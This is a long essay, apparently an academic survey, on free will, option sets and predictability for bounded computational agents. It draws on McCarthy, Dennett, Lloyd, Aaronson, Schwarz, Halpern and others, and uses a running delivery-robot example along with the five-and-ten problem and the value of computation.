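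Prediction can make a program smaller and easier to update. Suppose a building has 1,000 junctions, with three corridors meeting at each, and a robot may have to deliver to any junction. A situation-action table needs about a million entries, one for every pair of starting point and destination. A map of where each corridor leads needs only 3,000. A robot with the map has to search it before every turn, and so considers corridors that it won't take. If someone blocks a corridor, the engineer changes the map entries for its two ends. With the table, she would have to work out which entries were now wrong, and there might be a large number of them.

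The saving depends on predicting the results of acts that the program will not output. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* explains why those results are hard to define in general. A deterministic procedure in a deterministic world will select exactly one action, so it is unclear what "would happen" if it selected another. The robot's map covers the corridors but not its own program, so the robot avoids this problem in the same way as the engineer who worked out what going left was worth.

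### Whether a light switch chooses

Some versions of the computational account apply to far too many things. Suppose a system counts as choosing whenever nobody can learn its output without computing the function from its inputs to its outputs. The delivery robot then chooses, but so does a light switch, because predicting the light requires working out that "up" gives "on". A defender could accept that light switches choose, but then "choosing" would no longer distinguish the robot from the switch.

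Planets raise a similar problem. We could describe a planet as preferring the path it follows under the laws of motion, and treat all other paths as options it rejects. This description fits everything the planet does, but we learn nothing from it that we couldn't learn from the laws.

One reply is to require that the system evaluate alternatives internally. A light switch does not meet this requirement, because no part of it represents what would happen if the light stayed off. McCarthy imposes the requirement and accepts that it makes choice depend on a system's structure as well as its behaviour. For example, an ordinary program for noughts and crosses compares the results of its possible moves. The game is small enough that a programmer could instead store the right move for every position in a table. The two programs would play identically, but only the one that compares moves would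 have free will in McCarthy's sense.

A programmer can write a decision algorithm for noughts and crosses that directly outputs the only move it can output, by reading the move from a table. Yudkowsky seems to overlook such tables when he argues that nobody can write an algorithm like this. But somebody, or some earlier program, still had to compare moves to fill in the table.

Two thermostats illustrate the requirement. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit that turns on the heating. It compares the actual temperature with a target, but it doesn't compare two acts. A second thermostat has a small computer that predicts the temperature an hour ahead. The target is 20 degrees, and the computer predicts 21 degrees with the heating on and 18.5 with it off. It turns the heating on because 21 is closer to the target. On the computational account, this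 thermostat has two options, while the simple one has none. Having options in this sense implies nothing about whether the thermostat could be blamed for a cold room.

To evaluate alternatives, a system needs a part that represents the result of an act, and changing that part has to change which act the system takes. We can check this in the robot: if an engineer overwrites the value of going right with 0, the robot goes left. Critics may answer that a determined observer could find an evaluation of alternatives anywhere, perhaps in the moving atoms of the light switch. But she would have to decide that one arrangement of atoms stands for "the value of staying off" and then revise her interpretation at every moment to fit what the atoms did, so the evaluation would come from her interpretation rather than from the switch.

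The test is much harder to apply to animals, since nobody knows which parts of an ape's brain to change. McCarthy proposes a behavioural experiment instead. An ape moves a lever to push a prize off one side of a shelf or the other, and the prize bounces off six baffles before it falls to the ape or to a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. The ape practises on 32 of them. If it then succeeds with the other 32 straight away, it is probably following the prize's path in its head, because it can't have memorised arrangements it has never seen. The ape might still have found some simpler rule that fits all 64, so success would be good evidence but not proof.

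McCarthy thinks that nearly all animals react directly to their situation, as a frog does when it flicks out its tongue at a fly. Much of what people do is also a direct reaction. With practice, people often stop comparing consequences and respond automatically, which is usually an advantage because comparing is slow. Under the inner requirement, some people therefore have fewer options than they do in economists' models. If a shopper always picks up the same cereal without looking at the others, every cereal on the shelf is an option in an economist's model, but she has no options in McCarthy's, because only McCarthy's describes how she arrives at the act.

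### Judging from the outside

Another reply to the light-switch objection does not depend on what is inside the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes several *stances* for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will do whatever would best achieve its goals.

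The intentional stance is very useful against a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits, but a good player can often do so by looking for the best move. The stance also works for a light switch, since we could say that the switch wants to obey whoever flips it, but we gain nothing by this because we can make the same prediction from the wiring with less effort. On Dennett's approach, the important difference between the two is how much the stance helps us.

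Bounded agents cause trouble for this approach because they don't always do the rational thing. Suppose a chess program looks three moves ahead and walks into a trap that closes on the fourth. Someone who assumed it would play the best move would have predicted wrongly. If she knew its time was limited, she could expect mistakes, but she wouldn't know which ones. To predict this mistake, she has to know how far the program searches, which means using the design stance again.

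McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turn part of Dennett's idea into mathematics. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs and wants to describe it as pursuing a goal. The theorist invents an environment for the system, which needn't resemble its real one. At each step, the environment sends the system an input and may produce a success, but the system can't observe whether it does. The description fits if no other way of behaving would give a higher probability of at least one success.

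Every system fits at least one such description, because success can be defined so that it doesn't depend on what the system does, which makes all behaviour equally good. McGregor and colleagues prove the stronger result that some environment makes a system's behaviour better than any alternative if and only if the system is deterministic. Random behaviour can't be uniquely best, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do just as well.

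The light switch therefore qualifies. In one possible environment, success has a 50 per cent chance at every step as long as the light has always matched the position of the switch one step earlier, and becomes impossible after any mismatch. A light that always matches will eventually succeed with probability 1. A light that first fails at the third step has two chances, so its probability of success is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent. Any other failure also lowers the probability, so the switch's actual behaviour is uniquely best. A theorist can construct a similar environment for the noughts-and-crosses table, the robot and, if she divides its motion into steps, the planet.

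McGregor and colleagues admit that this sort of agent description, in which a system believes it must do exactly what it does, will rarely if ever be useful. They also say that their framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others. Their result still matters for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by behaviour alone. To exclude the light switch, a theorist has to require more than that a system acts as if it had a goal, for example by limiting how complicated the invented environment may be.

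The framework also takes the system's possible outputs as given. As with the fruit table, the theorist can compare the system's behaviour with other combinations of those outputs without assuming that these alternatives were open to the system.

The beliefs that the theorist attributes can also be strange. Suppose that, after one step, the system can't tell whether it has already succeeded. There is a 90 per cent chance that it has and would need action A to succeed again, and a 10 per cent chance that it hasn't and needs action B. Since only the first success counts, it should choose B, as if it were sure of the less likely possibility. McGregor and colleagues therefore update the attributed beliefs as though the system had learned that it hasn't succeeded yet, even when it has.

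This way of updating can fail when the system has limited memory. They show this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. In a simple form, a driver must leave the motorway at the second of two exits, but the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always leaves, he takes the first exit and fails, and if he never leaves, he fails too. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent chance of success. Once he has passed the first exit, the updated description includes only the correct exit, so a rational agent would be certain to take it. The driver still tosses his coin, so the description that fitted him at the first exit no longer fits him at the second.

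Agents that take time to think pose a further problem. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without having worked out that the square of that number is 49. In the framework, these count as the same belief because they are true in exactly the same situations. McGregor and colleagues think that a theory would need to separate them to explain patterns of delay and error, and that this would take considerable extra machinery. The delivery robot is in a similar position before it has calculated the value of going right. Its memory already contains everything that determines the value, but the robot can't yet compare that value with others.

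Another drawback of judging from outside is that the number of options may depend on who is watching. In an example from McCarthy's 2000 paper, superhuman Martians predict a chess program's move from the electronic state of the computer. A person with the code can run it on another machine and get the same answer. A human player without the code can rule out the obviously disastrous moves, but can't tell which of the remaining two the program will make. The program therefore has two possible moves for her and one for the Martians, and we can't infer from either number how many moves it compared.

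In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) takes the outside view and argues that an AI system has free will if we can't adequately explain what it does without treating it as an agent that meets his three conditions. He thinks deterministic algorithms are no more of an obstacle to free will than deterministic physics. He denies free will to thermostats and to chess computers, since we can describe a chess computer just as well by a rule that takes each position to the next one. McCarthy, who looks inside the chess program, says that it does have free will. List concedes in a footnote that stating the rule might require the program's objective function, which scores the moves, in which case the rule wouldn't really have eliminated choice from the explanation. His verdict on a system may also change as our explanations improve. If engineers found a simple mechanical account of a system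 they could previously explain only as an agent, he would have to withdraw the claim that it has free will, even though it would still be comparing the same moves in the same way.

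## Why a bounded agent cannot in general compute its choice in advance

The delivery robot doesn't know which way it will turn until it has calculated what going right is worth, and by then it has almost finished deciding. Adding a part that forecasts the robot's output can save time for a particular program. If the robot has gone right at this junction a hundred times and nothing has changed, a stored note saying "right" is a good forecast. But two arguments from the theory of computation prove that no forecasting method is both quick and correct for every program. People easily mistake them for proofs that nobody can predict a deterministic agent.

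### Doing the opposite of the forecast

Suppose a screen at the junction displays a forecast, and the robot's program reads the screen before the robot turns. An engineer has written the program to do the opposite of whatever the screen displays:

| Forecast on the screen | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Left | goes right |
| Right | goes left |

No forecast displayed on the screen can be correct, however much the forecaster knows. Yet the robot is deterministic, and the table correctly lists what it will do in each case. The forecaster can also predict the robot's response if she keeps her prediction off the screen. She chooses what the screen will display, looks up the response in the table, and writes it on a piece of paper that she keeps in her pocket, where the robot can't see it.

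The argument therefore limits what a forecaster can tell the robot, not what she can know about it. It also applies only to a robot that does the opposite of what the screen predicts, because if the robot always followed the screen, either forecast would come true.

The brain scientist Donald MacKay based an account of free will on a related point that doesn't require contrariness. Suppose someone reads a complete and accurate description of her own beliefs. If she comes to believe it, her beliefs change and the description is out of date. An onlooker can believe the same description and be right, as long as he doesn't tell her what it says.

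A *diagonal argument* uses a contrary program to prove something about all programs. Alan Turing used one in the 1930s to show that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the proof to what he calls deciders, which take in a problem and answer yes or no, or never answer. We number all the deciders and all the problems. A general forecasting method would then be able to fill in every cell of a table that begins like this:

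| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | yes | no | never answers |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | never answers |

If we had such a method, we could build a contrary decider. Given problem n, it looks up what decider n does with problem n, then answers "no" if it finds a "yes" and "yes" if it finds anything else. Its answers to these three problems are no, yes and yes, so it differs from each of the three deciders on at least one problem. But the contrary decider is a program too, so it has a number, g, and its own row in the table. Given problem g, it would have to give a different answer from its own. That is impossible, so the general method cannot exist.

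Many decisions remain predictable. Lloyd says that we can always predict some deciders and can sometimes predict any decider, but we cannot predict every decision. He adds that no method can tell in advance which decisions are predictable.

The proof allows deciders unlimited time, which real agents don't have. Lloyd therefore adds a deadline and counts no answer by then as a "no", just as a dog that hasn't decided to flee in time has to fight. Running a decider until the deadline then reveals its decision, so a general forecasting method does exist. The remaining question is how fast such a method can be.

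### No general short cut

Suppose each decider has T steps, where T may grow with the length of its program and of the problem, and some general method can always forecast the result within T steps. The contrary decider runs this method and reverses the answer, so it also finishes within T steps, ignoring the few extra steps needed for the reversal. The method must therefore forecast this decider correctly, but the decider does the opposite of the forecast, which is the same contradiction as before. Any general method must therefore take longer than T steps for some decisions. The proof follows a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who also showed that a number of steps proportional to T² is enough. For a limit of 1,000 steps, that is on the order of a million steps.

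The proof shows that a method covering *all* deciders must be slow for *some* decisions. It doesn't show how hard any particular decider is to predict, so it doesn't support the stronger conclusion Lloyd sometimes draws, that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must work at least as hard as the decider. For example, if someone adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time and then acts on the total, an onlooker can multiply 50 by 101 and get 5,050 long before she does.

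The theorem also measures computation in steps rather than seconds, so a computer that runs a thousand times faster than the robot can simulate every step of the robot's program and still finish first. Lloyd accepts this, and imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain and announces her decision while she is still deliberating. He says she might find this demoralising, or she might let the computer make all her decisions and spend the time on something more enjoyable. In an appendix to *A Turing test for free will*, he recalls a restaurant in Santa Fe where he would study the menu at length and then always order the same thing, so his wife could predict his order without a fast computer.

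A robot can't learn its decision sooner by simulating its own program step by step, because the simulation takes at least as long as deciding would have taken. A program that began by simulating its entire run would also have to simulate that simulation, and so on without end. Lloyd proves more generally that deciders that can answer questions about themselves, when given a deadline, cannot always work out their own decisions in the time it would take to make them. They can still use records of their habits to predict what they will choose, as Lloyd could have done at the restaurant.

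An outsider has a different handicap if she can't see everything inside the agent. *The Ammann Hypothesis* illustrates this with a fox chasing a hare, and claims that the fox needs the larger brain. The paper's example is a machine with two hidden states, A and B, which produces the symbol 0 when it stays in A, when it moves from A to B, and when it stays in B. An observer who sees a 0 can't tell which state the machine is in, so she has to track the probability of each state, which changes with every further 0. A very simple mechanism can therefore require a much more complicated predictor. The difficulty would disappear if the observer could look inside the machine.

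Writers have connected freedom with speed since at least 1971, when the statistician I. J. Good published *Free will and speed of computation*. But if people had free will only while they could outpace their predictors, a person could lose it because someone else bought a faster computer. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) argue that speed is irrelevant. They imagine a cook, John, who chooses among thousands of breakfasts. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scanned his brain and his flat the evening before, and a computer locked in a safe has been simulating them and correctly produces the omelette as its result. If the simulation finishes before breakfast, the scientists can show John a prediction; if it finishes afterwards, they can only show him that the previous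 evening's data were enough to produce the answer. Krumm and Müller think we should draw the same conclusion about his freedom in both cases.

In their view, what matters is how the computer got the answer. If it took a short cut that left out his memories of his wife, John might worry that the memories had nothing to do with his choice. If it couldn't get the answer without representing them, then the pattern of thoughts that makes him John also occurred inside the safe, so we can call that pattern the source of the decision. They name this *computational sourcehood*. They conjecture that a computer able to run any program can usually reproduce a program's output only by simulating it step by step. They haven't proved this, partly because it is hard to define "usually" and "step by step" so that the claim is neither trivial nor false.

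The conjecture develops Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*, that some processes have no short cuts. An astronomer can predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules, but Wolfram suspects that there is no such short cut for a brain. Many things without short cuts are not agents, though, including some of the simple grids of cells that Wolfram studied. Sourcehood might therefore explain what makes a decision John's own, but we would need some other reason to call it a decision.

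### What unpredictability has to do with free will

Lloyd thinks his theorems explain why people feel free. He proposes a test of four questions that a system can answer about itself: whether it makes decisions, whether it makes them by reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether it can model itself and other deciders, and whether it can predict its own decisions. A system that can honestly answer yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. A phone's operating system could pass, and Lloyd doesn't think it would need to be conscious to do so.

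However, people often can't predict what they will do, yet don't feel free. Hardly anyone knows when they will next sneeze, but nobody thinks of sneezing as a free choice. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022) disagrees with Lloyd on this point and attributes the feeling of freedom to recognising that there are choices and that selecting one will take more computation.

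Blum and Blum's model is the *Conscious Turing Machine*. Its long-term memory has many processors, and at every clock tick each submits a small piece of information to a competition. The winning piece enters a tiny short-term memory, which broadcasts it to all the processors. They count the broadcasts as the machine's conscious thoughts and everything else as unconscious.

Suppose the machine is playing chess. One processor broadcasts that there is a choice of moves, others suggest moves, and still others work out their consequences. The machine then makes the move it rates best. If someone asks how it decided, it can report the broadcasts but not the work inside the processors, so the decision may seem to have come from nowhere.

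Blum and Blum define free will as the ability to violate physics, so by their definition nothing has it. Quantum mechanics doesn't provide it, because chance events follow exact probabilities. They define the feeling of free will as the machine's sequence of conscious thoughts while it computes the consequences of its possible actions, and the exercise of free will as choosing the option it believes has the greatest utility. This computation takes time, during which the machine knows that it will choose whichever option it decides is best, but not which one that is.

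The account of the feeling of free will is plausible, and it doesn't depend on defining free will as the ability to violate physics, a definition that compatibilists and many libertarians would reject. That definition also conflicts with Blum and Blum's claim that a deterministic robot can "rightly" believe in its own free will. The robot would be right to believe that it compares options and acts on the result, which is roughly what McCarthy calls free will.

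In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that predictability matters, but not how long a prediction takes. He sets free will aside as largely outside science and studies *Knightian freedom*, named after economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can measure with probabilities. A system has this freedom if no outside observer could predict its behaviour, or even give reliable probabilities for it, by any method that obeys the laws of physics and doesn't destroy the system. A radioactive atom lacks it because physicists know its exact chance of decaying. The weather arguably lacks it too, since forecasters can give accurate probabilities of rain. The contrary robot lacks it because anyone with its program can predict it perfectly.

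Whether people are free in this sense is an empirical question, and Aaronson thinks nobody knows the answer. A brain might amplify microscopic details that no machine could measure without damaging the brain. Aaronson doesn't equate this freedom with free will, but he suspects that free will requires it. If a machine could predict all of Alice's choices, and she could check the predictions afterwards, he finds it hard to see why we would still say she has free will. He doesn't mind if the universe obeys mechanical laws, as long as nobody can actually build the machine.

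The physicist Tim Palmer accepts determinism but denies that it settles everything in advance. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (Palmer, 2025) starts from the fact that tiny differences can grow quickly. If a billiard ball's position is uncertain by one Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, its direction is completely uncertain after about 16 collisions. Palmer models this with a row of binary digits, in which the digits on the right describe large-scale features and those further left describe smaller ones. At each step, the rightmost digit drops out and the others move one place to the right, so small details gradually become large ones. On the usual view, infinitely many digits have had their values since the Big Bang. Palmer instead proposes *just-in-time initialisation*, in which the digits for scales below the Planck length acquire values only just before they affect larger scales.

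A person has no control over those digits, so Palmer adds a way to limit their effects. He illustrates this with a rounding method that some computer programs use to save energy. The program rounds 2.9 up to 3 with probability 0.9 and otherwise rounds it down to 2. A random number has a small effect on the result for 2.9, but it determines the result for 2.5. Palmer suggests that the brain uses past experience to control noise in a similar way. This would keep people from deliberating forever and encourage them to take sensible risks. He concludes that humans have free will.

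The model is probably not deterministic in the ordinary sense. If a digit has no value yet, today's state of the world and the laws of nature don't fix what will happen when it arrives. Palmer replies that he has changed the idea of an initial condition rather than that of determinism, but the change gives up the part of determinism that made people worry about free will. The model also faces the luck objection, because when a person's reasons are evenly balanced, the new digits determine what she does.

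List rejects the assumption that Aaronson and Lloyd share, that free will has much to do with prediction. In his view, unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A friend who knows that the shopper always prefers apples can predict what she will take, but the shopper can still meet List's three conditions. A radioactive atom is unpredictable but has no intentions.

List's position still depends partly on prediction, because he bases free will on the claim that we can't adequately explain what people do without treating them as agents. A machine that predicted people by some shortcut, without representing their goals or beliefs, would cast doubt on that claim. If Krumm and Müller's conjecture is true of people, such shortcuts will be rare, and even a perfect prediction of the shopper will contain her reasons for taking the apple.

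### The five-and-ten problem

A program that reasons about its own code can also get into difficulty by proving too much about what it will do. Suppose there is a $5 note and a $10 note on a table, and a program called A may take one of them. A knows its own code and what the notes are worth. It reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, in which logicians can also express statements about programs. It decides as follows:

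1. Is there a proof that "if A takes the five, it gets $5, and if A takes the ten, it gets $0"? If so, take the five.
2. If not, is there a proof that "if A takes the five, it gets $5, and if A takes the ten, it gets $10"? If so, take the ten.
3. If there is no proof of either, take the five.

A fuller version would go through every pair of payoffs, but these two are enough. In the last line, A takes a fixed action if it can prove nothing useful.

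The statement in line 1, S, is "if A takes the ten, it gets $0." In logic, S is false only if A takes the ten and gets some other amount. If A doesn't take the ten, S is vacuously true, whatever the note is worth. The note's value alone therefore doesn't make S false, even though S looks plainly false and it seems that A should go on to line 2 and take the ten.

Now suppose that S has a proof. Line 1 then makes A take the five. A gets $5, so the first half of S is true. A doesn't take the ten, so the second half is vacuously true. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, because it includes A's code. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, any such system that proves "if S has a proof, then S is true" also proves S. So S does have a proof, and A takes the five.

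A hasn't made a logical error, since S is true. But S is true only because A took the five, and A took the five because it had proved S. If lines 1 and 2 were swapped, A would find the sensible proof first and take the ten, but in a more complicated problem the programmer may not know which order is safe.

The delivery robot avoids this problem because it works out where "left" would take it without predicting its program's output. That is enough as long as nothing else in its surroundings depends on its code. Some decision theorists want A to handle cases where something does, such as a predictor that has read the program, so they let A reason about its own output.

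### Playing chicken

One way to block the bad proof is to add a rule at the start of the program that A takes a note at once if there is a proof that A will not take it. People who study such agents call this *playing chicken*, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other.

With the rule in place, suppose again that S has a proof. The system can also prove that if A takes the ten, it gets $10, because the ten is worth $10. Since A can't get both $0 and $10, the system can prove that A will not take the ten. The new rule then makes A take it, so the system has proved something false. This cannot happen if the system proves only truths, so in that case S has no proof. The statement in line 2 follows from what the notes are worth, so A finds a proof of it and takes the ten.

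So far, we have assumed that A can determine whether a proof exists, however long it might be. No program can do this in general, for much the same reason that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. A real program has to stop searching for a proof after some number of symbols.

Without the chicken rule, a longer search can make A do worse. Say that the sensible proof takes 200 symbols and that the proof of S, when there is one, takes 5,000:

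| Longest proof A will consider | What A finds | What A takes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 symbols | nothing | the five, as its fixed act |
| 1,000 symbols | the sensible proof | the ten |
| 10,000 symbols | the proof of S | the five |

The lengths are invented, but the pattern is realistic. Versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length show that, if the system writes proofs efficiently enough, the bad proof appears once the limit is high enough.

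The chicken rule still works with a limit, but it has to search further than the other lines. If A accepts payoff proofs of up to 10,000 symbols, a proof of S might take nearly all of them. Extending that proof to show "A will not take the ten" requires the value of the ten and a few more steps, perhaps another 300 symbols. If the chicken rule also stopped at 10,000, it could miss this conclusion, and A would go on to find the proof of S. The rule's limit should therefore be at least 10,300 symbols.

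A is still deterministic, and anyone with enough time can prove that it will not take the five by running it and recording every step. This proof must be longer than the chicken rule's limit, because otherwise A would have found it and taken the five. While A is deciding, its search cannot find anything that rules out either note. Both are therefore serious possibilities for A in Levi's sense, and A doesn't need act credences to keep them open.

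The chicken rule depends on A's assumptions being true. Suppose an engineer gives the delivery robot the same kind of program and, as a safety measure, adds the axiom that the robot never drives down the stairs. The robot immediately proves that it will not drive down the stairs, so the chicken rule makes it drive down them.

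## How limited computation narrows the options

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, uses an example to separate two senses of "can". Maisy is standing in front of a safe that opens if someone dials 448-961-5237. She knows that some number opens the safe, and she can dial any ten digits she likes. She can open the safe *effectively*, because one of the numbers she can dial would open it. But she can't open it *transparently*, which roughly means that she can't open it just by deciding to, because she doesn't know which number to dial.

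Schwarz thinks the transparent sense matters when we ask what someone ought to do. Suppose opening the safe would prevent a tragedy. Maisy knows that one of the decisions she could make would prevent it, but we wouldn't blame her for failing to make that decision.

The two senses lead to different lists of options. If the safe contains $1,000,000 and Maisy has one attempt, a modeller can list ten billion options, one for each number she might dial. Each has a one in ten billion chance of success, so it is worth a hundredth of a cent. If the modeller instead lists "open the safe" as a single option, it is worth $1,000,000, and Maisy looks irrational if she refuses to pay a dollar for the attempt. "Open the safe" therefore doesn't belong on her list, although "dial 448-961-5237", which would open it, does. This is true whether or not what she will dial is already determined.

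### Acts, decisions and motor commands

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that an agent must not only be able to take each of her options but also believe that she can. He adds that her options must depend only on her beliefs and desires, because otherwise she might be unable to know what she ought to do.

In Hedden's example, a hiker called Jane comes to a raging creek that she can cross on foot. A second hiker has the same beliefs and desires but faces a creek she can't cross. If only Jane had the option of crossing, neither hiker could tell from her beliefs whether she had it. But both can *decide* to cross. Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make now, not outward acts such as crossing a creek.

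*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) gives another argument for this view. Suppose one of your options is to raise your arm, and you think there is a small chance you have just become paralysed. If you raise your arm, you aren't paralysed, so the option looks better than keeping your arm down simply because it excludes a bad possibility. But wanting not to be paralysed is no reason to raise your arm. The problem seems to disappear if your option is only to decide to raise it.

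Schwarz nevertheless thinks that decisions have the same problems as acts. Someone can doubt that she has the willpower to make a decision, just as she can doubt that her arm will move. Decisions are also hard to describe at the right level of detail. In an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, an experienced marksman aims at a distant target and adjusts his posture to the wind, in effect choosing among thousands of ways to set his joints. "He decides to shoot at the target" fits all of them, but he wouldn't recognise the more precise "He decides to set his joints in exactly this way" as a description of what he is doing.

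Another proposal is that an act is an option only if the agent is certain that she can do it. This excludes crossing the creek, but it may not exclude opening the safe, since Maisy could be certain that one of her possible decisions would open it. A stricter version requires that merely deciding to do the act could make her certain that she *will* do it. This correctly excludes opening the safe, but it leaves very few options, because hardly anything about the world deserves complete certainty. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, combines a certainty requirement with Hedden's view, so an agent's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make.

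Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, attacks the assumption that options depend only on what is in the agent's mind:

1. For any agent at any moment, there could be another agent in exactly the same mental state who is about to be hit by an unseen bus.
2. Even a decision takes some time, so this other agent can't do anything before the bus arrives, and has no options.
3. If options depend only on mental states, the first agent has the same options as the second, which is none.

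Koon concludes that options must depend partly on the outside world. He proposes that an agent's options are all the combinations of the smallest movements she can consciously control, such as those of individual muscles. He counts mental acts as movements too. He admits that the list of options would be far too long for anyone to write out. Someone with only 40 muscles, each of which she could tense or relax, would have about a trillion options at every moment.

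Schwarz's own proposal suits machines particularly well. He imagines a robot that can send its motors a command which normally moves it to the left. The floor may be slippery or a glass wall may be in the way, so the robot expects the command to work only 80 per cent of the time. Its option is the command, not the movement. The robot represents each command with a label that carries no information about the world, and it learns from experience what usually follows. If it learns that the floor is wet, it can lower its estimate of the chance of moving left to 50 per cent without changing its list of options. Schwarz thinks we should model human decisions in the same way, with labels for whatever brain states control what a person does next.

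For the delivery robot, the labels are "left", "right" and "stay". The engineer knows this list, and she can treat a power cut or a burned-out motor as an uncertain state of the world. Nobody has a similar list for a person, so a modeller has to describe the person's options in ordinary words and check that the person knows how to carry them out. Neither method settles whether the agent has free will. Schwarz points out that researchers in artificial intelligence use decision theory while assuming they could predict what a program will do from its design and inputs.

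### An answer that takes too long to find

Maisy is missing a fact about the safe, but an agent can be in a similar position even when everything she needs follows from what she already knows. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes a bet on whether a particular whole number is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and saying "pass" wins $1. In one version, the number can have up to 40 binary digits, so it can be as large as about a trillion.

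Halpern and colleagues expect many people without a computer to pass unless the number is easy. Whether passing is the better choice depends on how the questioner picks the number. Fewer than 4 per cent of the numbers in this range are prime, so if the number is random, a person who says "not prime" without thinking wins more than $900 on average. If the questioner instead tosses a coin to choose between a large prime and the product of two large primes, a guess is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $0 on average, and it is better to pass.

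"Give the right answer" is now like "open the safe". The player can say "prime" or "not prime", and one of these is the right answer, but she can't give the right answer just by deciding to. Standard decision theory can't represent her doubt, because a prime number is prime in every possible state of the world, so the theory gives its being prime a probability of 1. Halpern and colleagues therefore allow for the impossible, as Williamson and Sandgren do. They add states in which a number counts as prime even though it isn't.

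Unlike Maisy, the player could work out the answer. She can divide the number by 2 and then by every odd number up to its square root, which is at most about a million. At ten seconds per division, this would take up to two months without sleep. Giving the right answer isn't an option if she has an hour, but it is if she has a year, because she knows a method that will finish in time. Her options therefore depend on the deadline, how fast she can calculate, and what she knows.

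Information that only saves work can also be valuable. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, someone would gain $1,000,000 by learning a secret number between 1 and 1,000, which is locked in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits of the combination give her no information about the secret number, so their value is zero under the usual way of calculating the value of information. But if she can try one combination a second, knowing them reduces the time she needs to try all the possibilities from about 35,000 years to 12 days.

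### What a calculation is worth

The *value of computation* is the expected gain from thinking further before acting, minus any loss the thinking causes. Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* credits Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald with a general method for a program to estimate how a calculation would affect what it intends to do. The delivery robot is simple enough that we can work out the value exactly.

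Going left is worth 6, and before the robot calculates, going right has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the robot has to choose now, it should go left. If it calculates first, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will find that going right is worth 10 and do that, and a 50 per cent chance that it will find that going right is worth 0 and go left for 6. The expected gain from calculating, before subtracting the cost, is

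0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 6 = 2.

| | Calculating costs 1 | Calculating costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Go left at once | 6 | 6 |
| Go right at once | 5 | 5 |
| Calculate, then take the better road | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 3 = 5 |

If calculating subtracts 1 from the robot's total, the robot should calculate. It then finds that going right is worth 10, goes right, and ends up with 9. If calculating subtracts 3, the robot should go left at once, and it never takes the better road. It can't simply decide to "take the better road", because it must first calculate which road is better, and that isn't worth losing 3. An onlooker who already knows what each road is worth may overlook this and think the robot has made a mistake, because it could have written "right" to the register without calculating anything.

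The robot chooses left from the menu {left, right, stay} when the penalty for thinking is 3, but right when the penalty is 1, although its goals and the roads are the same. An economist who saw only the first choice would conclude that the robot prefers going left. A choice function for a bounded agent therefore needs both the menu and the penalty for thinking as inputs.

A calculation is worth something only if it might change what the agent does. If going left were worth 12, the robot would go left whatever it found out about going right, so the calculation would be worthless even if it took no time. The calculation is also worth less when the robot is already fairly sure of the answer. If it thought there was a 90 per cent chance that going right was worth 10, it would go right without calculating, for an expected value of 9. Calculating first would raise the expected value only to 0.9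 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6.

An agent that values calculations one at a time can stop too early. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent who has to guess whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1. A correct guess scores 1, and the agent can first read a series of signals, each more likely to be right than wrong, but every signal it reads lowers its score. Suppose each signal is right 70 per cent of the time and lowers the score by 0.02. After one signal, the agent has a 70 per cent chance of guessing correctly. A second signal adds nothing by itself, because it either agrees with the first or leaves the two tied, so an agent that considered only the next signal would stop here. But if the agent reads a second signal, and a third whenever the first two disagree, its chance of guessing correctly rises to 78.4 per cent. This takes 1.42 extra signals on average, which lower the expected score by less than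 0.03, while the better chance of a correct guess raises it by 0.084.

### Deciding how long to decide

The robot has to do some arithmetic to compare a calculation's expected gain with the reward it loses by calculating, and this arithmetic reduces its reward too. Suppose calculating reduces the reward by 1 at half of the junctions and by 3 at the others, and the robot can find out which by running a check. If it always goes left, it gets 6 on average. If it always calculates, it gets 7 at half of the junctions and 5 at the rest, which is also 6 on average. If it checks first and calculates only where the reduction is 1, it averages 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5, minus whatever the check takes away. The check is worth running only if it takes away less than 0.5. But the robot would need a further calculation to find this out, and might then consider whether that calculation was worth doing.

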